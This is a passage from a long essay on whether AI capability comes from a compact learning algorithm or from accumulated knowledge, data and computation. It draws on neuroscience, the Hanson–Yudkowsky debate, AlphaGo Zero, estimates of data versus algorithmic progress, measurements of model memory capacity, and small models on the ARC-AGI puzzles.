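The case for a compact learning method is stronger for the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that the cortex has a similar structure throughout. Byrnes describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. If the same circuit can support vision, hearing and planning, the genome may need to encode it only once. The main visual area contains about 200 million neurons, but building it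 could take no more genetic code than building a much smaller region if growth repeats a pattern.

In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That region developed cells that respond to edges at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as with a normal visual cortex. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* treats this as some of the best evidence that nearly all significant mental algorithms are learned. On this account, people inherit only a learning and reward system, a rough overall layout and a small library of simple circuits.

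The essay also cites computer models in which many different learning algorithms developed cortex-like features after training on images or sounds. It calls these models a "computational proof" that the cortex uses one algorithm, but they do not prove this. If many algorithms produce the same features, finding those features in the cortex cannot show which algorithm it uses, or whether every region uses the same one. The models do show that data can create structure that looks designed.

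Some structure does seem to be inborn. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight. Damage to the area of human cortex that responds selectively to faces can permanently impair the ability to recognise faces. Zador gives a similar example from the hippocampus, where cells that each fire when an animal is in a particular place together form a map of its surroundings. Rat pups form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, although its content depends on where they go.

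A brain area can specialise in a task it didn't evolve for. Literate adults have a region in nearly the same place that responds to written words, although writing is only about 5,000 years old. Its position probably depends on existing connections to vision and language. The same could be partly true of the face area, but that wouldn't explain why monkeys that have never seen a face prefer to look at faces. The cortex may therefore have a common circuit and still inherit useful biases about what to connect and what to look at.

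Byrnes accepts that there is much inborn machinery outside the cortex, but he believes human intelligence comes mainly from the cortex's learning method. He calls this method a "simple(ish) core" and thinks nobody has discovered it. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's layers do. A complete theory could be turned into a program that learns language, controls a body and invents new science, but simulations based on the existing theories have so far been only toy models.

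Byrnes argues that a simple method could exist even though AI companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better methods without finding it. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in potentially profitable technologies are rare. But he notes that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and that a proof can be elegant even if it is hard to find. Judea Pearl's account of causality was also simple in hindsight, though it came after decades of confusion.

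Those cases show that a short idea can go undiscovered, but not that the cortex contains one. We would also expect neuroscientists to have failed to explain the cortex if it worked by many interacting tricks. Critics suggest that neural networks may already learn much as the cortex does, in which case they lack something else that the brain has. Byrnes believes that language models lack the core and will never acquire it through further development, but he says he does not argue for this in the essay. A mouse's cortex has the same basic organisation as a human's, so the circuit alone is not enough to produce a scientist.

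The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks evolution put much of the brain's detail into the signals that train it. In 2016, he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that different brain regions learn from different signals, which change as a person develops. A crude inborn signal could draw an infant's attention to faces, much as imprinting draws a gosling to its mother, and leave the cortex to learn the rest. The learning method could then be short even if the full recipe for a capable mind were long. A researcher who copied only the cortex would have a powerful learner without the signals that guide what it learns.

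### The bitter lesson

The history of AI provides evidence that doesn't depend on understanding the brain. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped develop reinforcement learning, argued in a 2019 essay called *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods usually outperform methods built on human expertise once computers are powerful enough. Researchers liked building their knowledge of chess, Go, speech and vision into programs, and it helped at first, but those programs later lost to ones that relied on large amounts of search or learning.

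Sutton considers the contents of minds hopelessly complex, and takes this as a reason to build methods that can discover those contents instead of writing them in by hand. He therefore agrees with Hanson about how much content a capable mind holds, but disagrees with projects like Cyc about how the mind should acquire it.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, replied within a week that people were still contributing ingenuity, but to different parts of the work. The networks that had transformed image recognition were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small detector at every position in a picture. Designers had built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left, so the network did not have to learn it. People had also chosen the network's structure and labelled its training pictures. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count all this work,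 as well as the cost of computing.

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google reported on an image network with much less of this structure built in. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. Learning could replace most of the designers' knowledge, but it needed far more data. This supports both Sutton's prediction about which methods win as resources grow and Brooks's point that the knowledge has to come from somewhere.

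Zador argued in a 2019 essay that only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's could match human abilities, and judged that AI could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Language models have since gone far beyond a four-year-old in both, and nobody designed them to copy the brain's wiring.

Sutton's bitter lesson is a claim about general methods rather than a single one. The winning programs in chess, speech and vision were very different from one another, and each could be more general than its hand-built rivals without working for everything. Sutton's examples support using short methods over long lists of rules, but they don't show how many methods a broadly capable machine needs.

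### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

In 2018, AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether intelligence has a compact theory, comparing it with momentum and biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can use that definition to make exact predictions. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can look at an animal and write a simple equation for its fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo called the mindset that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness "realism about rationality", and he was sceptical of it.

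AIXI's one-line definition does not change his mind. He observes that animals obey the laws of physics, but those laws are not a simple and useful description of biology. To the argument from mathematics and rockets, he replies that people can cope with tasks their ancestors never faced, but animals can also thrive in places where their ancestors never lived. Rabbits multiplied across Australia, for instance, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a short formula.

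Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, replied that he would place rationality closer to fitness than to momentum, though he later added that some aspects might resemble momentum. He didn't think much depended on the choice. Fitness has no simple formula, but the theory of evolution still explains why animals are the way they are. Biologists have also built further theories on it, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Demski thinks a similar theory may exist for rational agents, and that researchers should want to find it.

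Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that a theory of rationality would help anyone build things. He thought people can build complicated technology only from ideas that give extremely precise predictions, just as programmers can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits underneath. He argued that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that have taken them, not the mathematics of reproductive fitness. Demski answered that the theory of evolution has few everyday uses partly because evolution is slow, and that the theory would matter a great deal to anyone trying to establish life on other planets. He thought the useful question was whether a theory of rationality would apply to intelligent machines in particular.

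Demski's comparison suggests that intelligence could also resemble natural selection itself, a simple process with intricate results. Understanding natural selection doesn't enable anyone to design a horse, but a learning algorithm can be useful to people who don't understand what it produces. With the right one, they can supply data and computing power and let it run.

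## Do today's AI systems get their ability from the algorithm or from the data?

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from the rules alone. It needed computing power but no records of human games. After three days it could beat any human, and it became the strongest version yet of AlphaGo, a series of programs that had already defeated the world's best players.

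The program has one neural network, which takes a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win. At first these numbers are close to random. The program plays against itself, and before each move it uses the network to search promising continuations, which usually turns up a better move than the network's first guess. After each game, training adjusts the network's parameters to bring its guesses closer to the moves the search chose and its estimates closer to the actual result. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from.

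In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side. People had developed openings and tactics for centuries and taught them to children, and DeepMind's program played better without any of it. As he read Hanson, this kind of accumulated knowledge should have prevented rapid gains, and no single laboratory should have got far ahead of everyone else. Yet in about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far beyond professionals' reach. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

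Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was only one more simple tool, and that going from N tools to N + 1 is hardly any evidence about how large N has to be. One reader objected that the new tool had replaced a complicated combination of older ones, which made the whole system simpler.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post doubted that the method would suit chess, where fast search matters more. Within two months, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used much the same method, trained for a day and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. The same commenter calculated that AlphaZero had roughly 5,000 times as much processing power, and that this much extra hardware might have improved Stockfish by about the same margin. Even so, the method evidently wasn't specific to Go, since AlphaZero learned both chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Each game needed a separate training run, which produced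 its own parameters.

In these games, both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and a program can play millions of practice games and know for certain who won each one. Everything about good play follows from the rules, but most knowledge can't be derived this way. Another commenter pointed out that someone who has never been to China can learn about it only from other people. When DeepMind turned to StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map, it began the training with human games.

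AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that a short method can replace a large body of human knowledge when the rules already imply that knowledge, but weak evidence about subjects that require observation. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system, but warned that anyone who relies on this difference between Go and the real world assumes that even a very fast AI could not quickly absorb facts about it.

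### A large file with a short description

AlphaGo Zero's parameters take up megabytes, which might suggest that playing Go well requires a lot of irreducible detail. But a short program produced them from the rules and some random numbers, and a computer can generate the random numbers from a seed, which is a starting number of perhaps 64 bits. If the computer does every calculation in the same order, it will produce the same parameters again. So

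K(parameters) ≤ K(training program and rules) + K(seed) + a small constant.

The corresponding bound for a language model included a term for the data. Here that term disappears, because the program makes its own data.

Hanson's side can't use a file's size as evidence that its contents have no short description. But even when a short description exists, Yudkowsky's side can't assume that the thing it describes is easy to produce. Anyone who has only the training program must repeat thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips to get the player.

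In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that description length makes AlphaZero's parameters seem to contain almost no information because it assumes unlimited computation. They propose measuring epiplexity instead, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data.

To define it, take all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P for which

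|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

is smallest. The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of further bits it takes to record the data with the program's help, which is small if the program gives high probabilities to what actually occurs. The epiplexity is the length of the winning program. The second term measures whatever still looks random to an observer with that much time.

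For a million coin tosses, the winning program assigns equal probability to heads and tails. It is a few bits long and leaves a million bits of randomness. Now suppose an encryption program stretches a secret 256-bit key into a million bits. The result has a small description length, since the key and the encryption program are enough to reproduce it. But if the encryption is secure, nobody without the key can, in a realistic time, do noticeably better than treating the bits as coin tosses. To that observer, the data contain almost no structure and nearly a million bits of randomness.

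Computation can create structure as well as apparent randomness. Finzi and colleagues showed this with rows of 64 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers trained neural networks to predict a row's state after 48 steps. The networks learned to predict rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they improved slowly for a long time and learned a great deal, although all three rules are equally short.

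In another experiment with rule 54, networks that had to predict the final row directly learned more structure as their computation increased. Finzi and colleagues think they were learning which patterns travel along the row and what happens when these collide. Networks that could write out every intermediate row did worse with little computation, but above a certain amount they abruptly found a much shorter solution, probably by applying the rule one step at a time.

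This is a reason for a mind to have Hanson's many tools even in a world with simple laws, because specific knowledge can save computation. A mind without enough computing power to work out everything from first principles has to know more. The researchers expect that more computation will usually reveal more structure in natural data, so AI systems may not become simpler as computers improve.

### One language model in numbers

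Nobody knows of a short program that could reproduce the text people have written, so for language models the data term stays in the bound. The open model nanochat shows how large that term is. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released nanochat in October 2025 with all the code needed to train it. The table gives the sizes for his basic version, at eight bits per character and 16 bits per parameter.

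| | Size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Code | about 334,000 characters | 2.7 million |
| Parameters | 561 million | 9 billion |
| Text for the main stage of training | about 54 billion characters | 430 billion |

The parameters take up more than 3,000 times as much space as the code, and the text nearly 50 times as much as the parameters. Compression would shrink the text several-fold but leave it far larger than the code.

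Nanochat's 8,000 or so lines of code don't include all the work behind it. They rely on PyTorch, a much larger library that carries out the arithmetic on many kinds of chip. They also leave out the work of choosing the training text, which another team did by using a language model to rate web pages for educational value, then training a filter on the ratings. And nanochat is weak by current standards, roughly comparable to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The leading companies don't publish their code, which is surely longer.

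Most of the text never ends up in the parameters, and most other kinds of data contain even less that a network can use. Finzi and colleagues estimated how much structure networks extracted from different kinds of data. The networks extracted the most from text, followed by chess games and then small pictures. More than 99 per cent of the information in the pictures was unpredictable detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel. The researchers think these differences help explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks, while training on pictures does not.

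The order of the data also matters. Some networks trained on chess games that listed the moves before the final position, and others trained on the same games with the final position first. Games in the second format are harder to predict, because the network has to infer the moves that led to the position. Networks trained on that format learned more structure and were later better at judging who was ahead, though no better at solving chess puzzles.

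Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. A mystery writer may choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to solve the crime. A network trained to predict human writing may therefore learn methods the writers never used. So even when nearly all the information comes from the data, some of the ability comes from the computation the learning algorithm applies to it.

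### Where did the improvement come from?

The sizes of the code and the data don't show which of them made language models better over time. Researchers usually estimate "algorithmic progress" as the improvement that extra computation doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this remainder includes better data as well as better algorithms, so the term is probably a misnomer.

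One well-known estimate is that algorithmic progress cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes were responsible. In a small modern network, they swapped one improvement at a time for its older equivalent and measured how much more computation the network then needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing an older type of network, predicted a total saving of a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9.

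Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Before 2017, leading language models were often LSTMs, networks that read text in order and carry a limited memory forward. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continues up to the computing budgets of 2023, an LSTM would need 352 times as much.

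A 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between parameters and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contribute 2.6. Together with the transformer, these multiply to about 3,360, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

This favours Yudkowsky's view that one idea can outweigh a long list of small ones. But the transformer helped so much only because companies spent years building bigger computers to run it. Its inventors also published it, so no single project kept the advantage. The figures are uncertain too, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the factor of 352 is extrapolated far beyond that size.

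*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the dependence on scale with a deliberately extreme formula, C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A leaves capability at 100, while doubling T raises it to 400. The appendix also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building larger systems. If so, researchers with less computing power might have come up with different ideas.

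Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, which may matter more than anything they tested. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) notes that the open model Qwen3 performs far better than the older Llama 2, although their architectures are almost the same. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which were more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that people test. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment that would train old and new designs on both old and new data.

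*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. At the largest computing budget, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, better data reduced the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so a new design rarely needed new data to be useful.

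The study lists several reasons not to apply these numbers to the largest models. Small networks can store little, so they benefit more from carefully filtered data. The test questions were fairly easy and mostly multiple choice. And many design improvements don't save computation at small scale but keep training from breaking down at large scale.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Patel's oldest design, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which dominates Gundlach and colleagues' results. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a network predicts text, while Patel measured how well it answers questions, a task where well-chosen data should help most. Both found only modest savings from changes to the transformer since its introduction.

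Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar conclusion. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have raised efficiency at most tenfold. He attributes the rest to better data, ways of handling longer texts, and engineering that makes full use of the chips. The engineering gains are limited because no chip can run above 100 per cent of its capacity. Some advances, such as training models to reason at length before they answer, can't be measured as gains in efficiency.

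Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, which Karpathy used to match GPT-2's performance for $73, about 600 times less than the $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. This shows that his account is possible, but many other sets of factors give the same product, so it doesn't show that he is right. He also says he has no experience training language models.

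He takes this history as mild support for the idea that once people have a method, they soon get close to the best it can do with the data and hardware available. If he is right, improving a learning algorithm takes less detailed work than Hanson's view suggests, though assembling good data may still take a lot of work.

### Paying for practice

AI companies spend heavily on preparing data. Millidge reported in 2025 that two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, and he believed most of it came from preparing data for the big AI laboratories. Doctors and people with PhDs write questions, model answers and the reasoning behind those answers.

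The laboratories also use custom training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and receives a score. According to Millidge, some are near-perfect copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, and others imitate a browser or a computer's file system. Suppliers also record people doing common tasks in these environments.

He sees this as a return of expert systems, except that the experts now supply examples for a network to imitate, rather than supplying rules. He argues that if models need this much help with each kind of work, they still lack the core of learning that a truly general AI would have. He doubts that experts could cover every human skill this way, and has become somewhat less confident that truly general AI will arrive soon. On this reading, current systems are a lot like the ones Hanson described, with abilities that people have to add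 piece by piece.

The purchases also fit the view that the models already have a general learning method, since even a general learner needs tasks to practise on. Unlike an expert system's rules, a training environment doesn't contain the solutions to its tasks. It signals whether an attempt succeeded, and the model has to find a method itself, as AlphaGo Zero did from the rules of Go. Companies also have a commercial reason to train on popular tasks, since even a small improvement there is worth a lot of money.

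Testing how well the practice transfers would distinguish these readings. A limited set of environments may be enough if a model trained on a hundred websites can handle an unfamiliar one, and then an unfamiliar accounting program. But if each new kind of software needs its own copy for training, the cost will keep growing with the number of tasks. Companies' spending can't show which reading is right, because it would be high in both cases.

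### Who predicted this better?

In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong went through the record of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and scored the predictions that later events could test.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is entering knowledge by hand, as in Cyc, promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Probably not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
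| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one system work in others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| How important is computing power? | Much less than algorithms | Very | Hanson |
| Can AI do without most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Unclear |

The reviewer thought Hanson had done slightly better overall. It was also unclear whether progress would need only a few insights. The steady, small improvements looked like what Hanson had predicted, while one fairly simple network that could do many different things looked like what Yudkowsky had predicted.

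Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about computing power. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's, but AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of hardware. A short algorithm could still need that much hardware.

In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with two of the verdicts. He favoured Yudkowsky on the question about sharing, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse little of the old ones. He favoured Hanson on the question about human knowledge, because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating people, and programs like AlphaGo Zero were the exception. He also thought it reasonable to postpone judgement on most of the questions.

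Since then, it has become common for developers to train small models on the output of large ones, a practice known as distillation. The small model gains much of the large one's ability without copying its parameters. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the computation needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen so quickly. Christiano was right that developers seldom reuse old parameters in new systems, but what one system has learned now spreads to others much as Hanson expected.

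The claim that AI systems need human knowledge is now less certain, because models also learn by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned. But Millidge points out that this works only because models trained on human text already succeed some of the time. A network with random parameters would almost never solve a problem in mathematics or programming, so there would be almost no successes for training to reinforce. Nobody has reported a system that reached the same breadth of ability without human text.

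## How small can a capable system be?

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy estimated that the leading language models had about a trillion parameters. If most of those parameters store facts such as birth dates, the part that reasons may be much smaller, and somebody could build it on its own. Karpathy calls this part the "cognitive core". A post of his in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* describes a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

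Karpathy said in an interview with Patel that the core would keep "the algorithms for thought" and look up facts when it needed them. He thinks models are so large because much of the internet is junk, such as strings of stock-ticker symbols, and compressing it is mostly memory work. People are bad at memorising text, and he considers this an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns. He guesses that in 20 years a model with a billion parameters could hold a very productive conversation, though it might have to look up some facts.

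Patel asked why it would need even that many, given how quickly models of the same quality had been shrinking. Karpathy felt that anything interesting takes at least a billion adjustable numbers, though he had no calculation to support this. He added that a core would need some basic knowledge, because a model that looks everything up can't think in its head.

Examples of good thinking also come mixed with facts in training text. In a 2024 post quoted by Simon Willison, Karpathy concluded that models must get larger before they can get smaller, because it takes a large model to rewrite that text in a better form. According to The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again*, Karpathy believes that even a network the size of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) could count as smart if its training data were perfect.

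In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be separated so cleanly from knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples, and the ability may disappear without them. He also cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs broad concepts and small models have no room for them, removing trivia won't be enough to make a small model reason well.

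A fair test would give a small model and a large one the same unfamiliar problems, along with every fact needed to solve them. If the small model did about as well, Karpathy would be right, since the large model's extra parameters would have been storing facts. If the small model fell well behind, the extra parameters must have held something that nobody can look up, such as a sense of which method suits which problem. The evidence so far is less direct.

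### How many facts fit in a network?

To measure how much information networks store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained them on short biographies of invented people. They gave each person a random name, birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, so that a network could not infer these details and had to store them. They then calculated the smallest number of bits that could account for what each network had learned, and divided it by the number of parameters.

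Networks of many sizes and designs stored about two bits per parameter, provided that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to one bit. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits. Junk text did much more harm. When it made up seven-eighths of the training data and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages with a special symbol reduced the loss to a factor of two. This supports Karpathy's complaint about the internet, although cleaner data would help a network store more facts as well as free up space for reasoning.

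These figures turn a parameter count into a rough ceiling. In the invented biographies there are 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birthplaces, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two choices of pronoun. One person's details therefore take

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 48 bits.

Recording which names occur adds about three bits per person. A network with a billion parameters can store about two billion bits, which is enough for five facts about each of roughly 40 million people, or 200 million facts in total. Storing them would leave no room for anything else, including grammar.

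At two bits per parameter, seven billion parameters hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. That estimate is much less certain than the measurement of two bits per parameter, because it depends on the roughly 20 billion words in those sources containing less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each, on average.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random strings and measured how much shorter a record of the strings could be made by using the network. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure on a different family of networks and found 0.78 bits per parameter.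 The ceiling therefore depends on the network and its training, and two bits is only a convenient middle value.

When Morris and colleagues trained networks on ordinary text, the networks memorised individual passages until their memory was full. With more data, they memorised less of each passage and learned more patterns that applied to many passages. Limited memory seems to push networks towards general patterns, as Karpathy believes it does in people. But developers can get the same effect by adding data, without making the network smaller.

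### Do skills shrink faster than facts?

Models of a given size have improved quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this with "capability density", the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's performance, divided by the number the model actually has. A model that does as well as a reference model twice its size has a density of two. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) still cites the original result, based on 29 open models, that the highest density doubles about every 3.3 months. If that continued, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall about twelvefold a year.

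The tests behind this trend mix reasoning with knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to isolate knowledge with 1,400 questions whose answers can't be deduced, such as the year a minor museum opened or the field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size. If facts had become easier to compress at the rate of the densing law, accuracy across 100 models with known release dates should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month after controlling for size. The actual rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

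We would expect this pattern if better methods can compress skills but not facts. Li's selection of questions may exaggerate it, because he dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours questions on which larger models do better. The densing law may also exaggerate progress in skills. Li illustrates it with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, a factor of ten in about three years. The rate he quotes, doubling every 3.5 months, would give a factor of more than 1,000 over the same period.

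Most small models get much of their skill from larger ones, through distillation. In ordinary training, a network learns only which word came next. A small model trained on a large one's probabilities also learns which other words would have been nearly right, so it gets far more information from each example. Quanta Magazine describes a related method in which the large model writes clean training data for the small one.

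In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this to reasoning. It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its large reasoning model. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters and solved 29 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, against 9 per cent for OpenAI's much more general GPT-4o. On graduate-level science questions it scored 34 per cent, against 50 for GPT-4o and an expected 25 for random guessing. Much of its skill at mathematics did not carry over to science, where knowledge also matters.

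So a billion parameters can hold a lot of reasoning ability in one field. These results don't show that the same number could hold a core with the breadth of a large model, and someone had to build the large model first.

### Tiny networks and coloured grids

Some much smaller systems have done well on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles that François Chollet designed in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the second grid follows from the first by a hidden rule, such as "extend the green line until it meets the red one, turning at walls". The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorising old answers shouldn't help.

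A program can still solve many of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and one such search scored 40 per cent. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains that the designers of the second version, ARC-AGI-2, removed or changed puzzles that were easy to solve that way. In one of the new puzzles, a person may see spaceships with particles inside them. The solver has to take the particles out and line them up in front of each ship's nose.

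*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) tested the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, on both versions. The network has only two layers but uses them repeatedly. It starts with a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. The table compares its scores on the public puzzles with those of large language models from the same year.

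| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The result won the top paper award in the contest reviewed in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But the language models were trained on general text, while the tiny network was trained only on puzzles of this kind, including 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted variants of each.

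The system also needs a label that identifies the puzzle. Every variant of every puzzle has its own label, a list of 512 numbers that training adjusts. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced the correct labels with blank or random ones, and accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero. They suggest that each label may act as a key to a stored program for that puzzle, which the small network then carries out. For 960 puzzles with 1,000 variants each, the labels contain about 490 million numbers, 70 times as many as the network's 7 million parameters, so counting only the network greatly understates the system's size.

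Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the trained network gained little from the repeated reasoning, reaching 94 per cent of its final accuracy after the first step. Taking a majority vote over its answers to 1,000 variants of each puzzle helped more, raising the score from 29.25 to 40 per cent.

The design works on other puzzles, but what it learns from one type doesn't carry over to another. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each type. The best version for hard Sudokus solved 87.4 per cent of them after training on 1,000 puzzles and their variants, but the same design solved no mazes. A version that combined information across the grid differently solved 85.3 per cent of the mazes and 74.7 per cent of the Sudokus. Doubling the number of layers made the Sudoku network worse, because the larger network fitted its few training examples too closely.

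Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced the separate draft and working numbers with a single set, some of which change quickly and others slowly. This raised the published score on one ARC test by 5.4 points, to about 50 per cent, and on another by 0.5 points, to about 8 per cent. Yudkowsky's side would expect a simpler method to do better, but these networks still train on the kind of puzzle they are tested on.

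Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, went further and used no earlier training at all. Their program, CompressARC, starts each puzzle with a fresh network of 76,000 parameters. It spends about 20 minutes looking for a short description of the grids it can see, by minimising

bits to specify the network's input + bits to correct its errors on the known grids.

The network also has to fill in the missing grid. Liao and Gu reason that a short description will have captured the rule, so the network's output there is probably the answer. This is a practical method related to Solomonoff induction, although the description length it counts leaves out the network's own parameters. CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

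Liao and Gu built much of the knowledge in by hand. They designed the network to treat all colours alike, to handle rotated and reflected patterns consistently, and to include operations such as shifting a pattern by one square. They refined these choices using the public training puzzles. A standard image network that learned only from the example pairs in each puzzle solved 0.75 per cent of puzzles. CompressARC keeps nothing it learns from one puzzle for the next, and its built-in operations suit coloured grids, so it would need a new design for chemistry or law. It shows that preferring short descriptions can solve real problems, but only when combined with specific assumptions about those problems.

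### Memory outside the model

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with short turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated attempts, and 99.9 per cent with another.

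ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarize long histories.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
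|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

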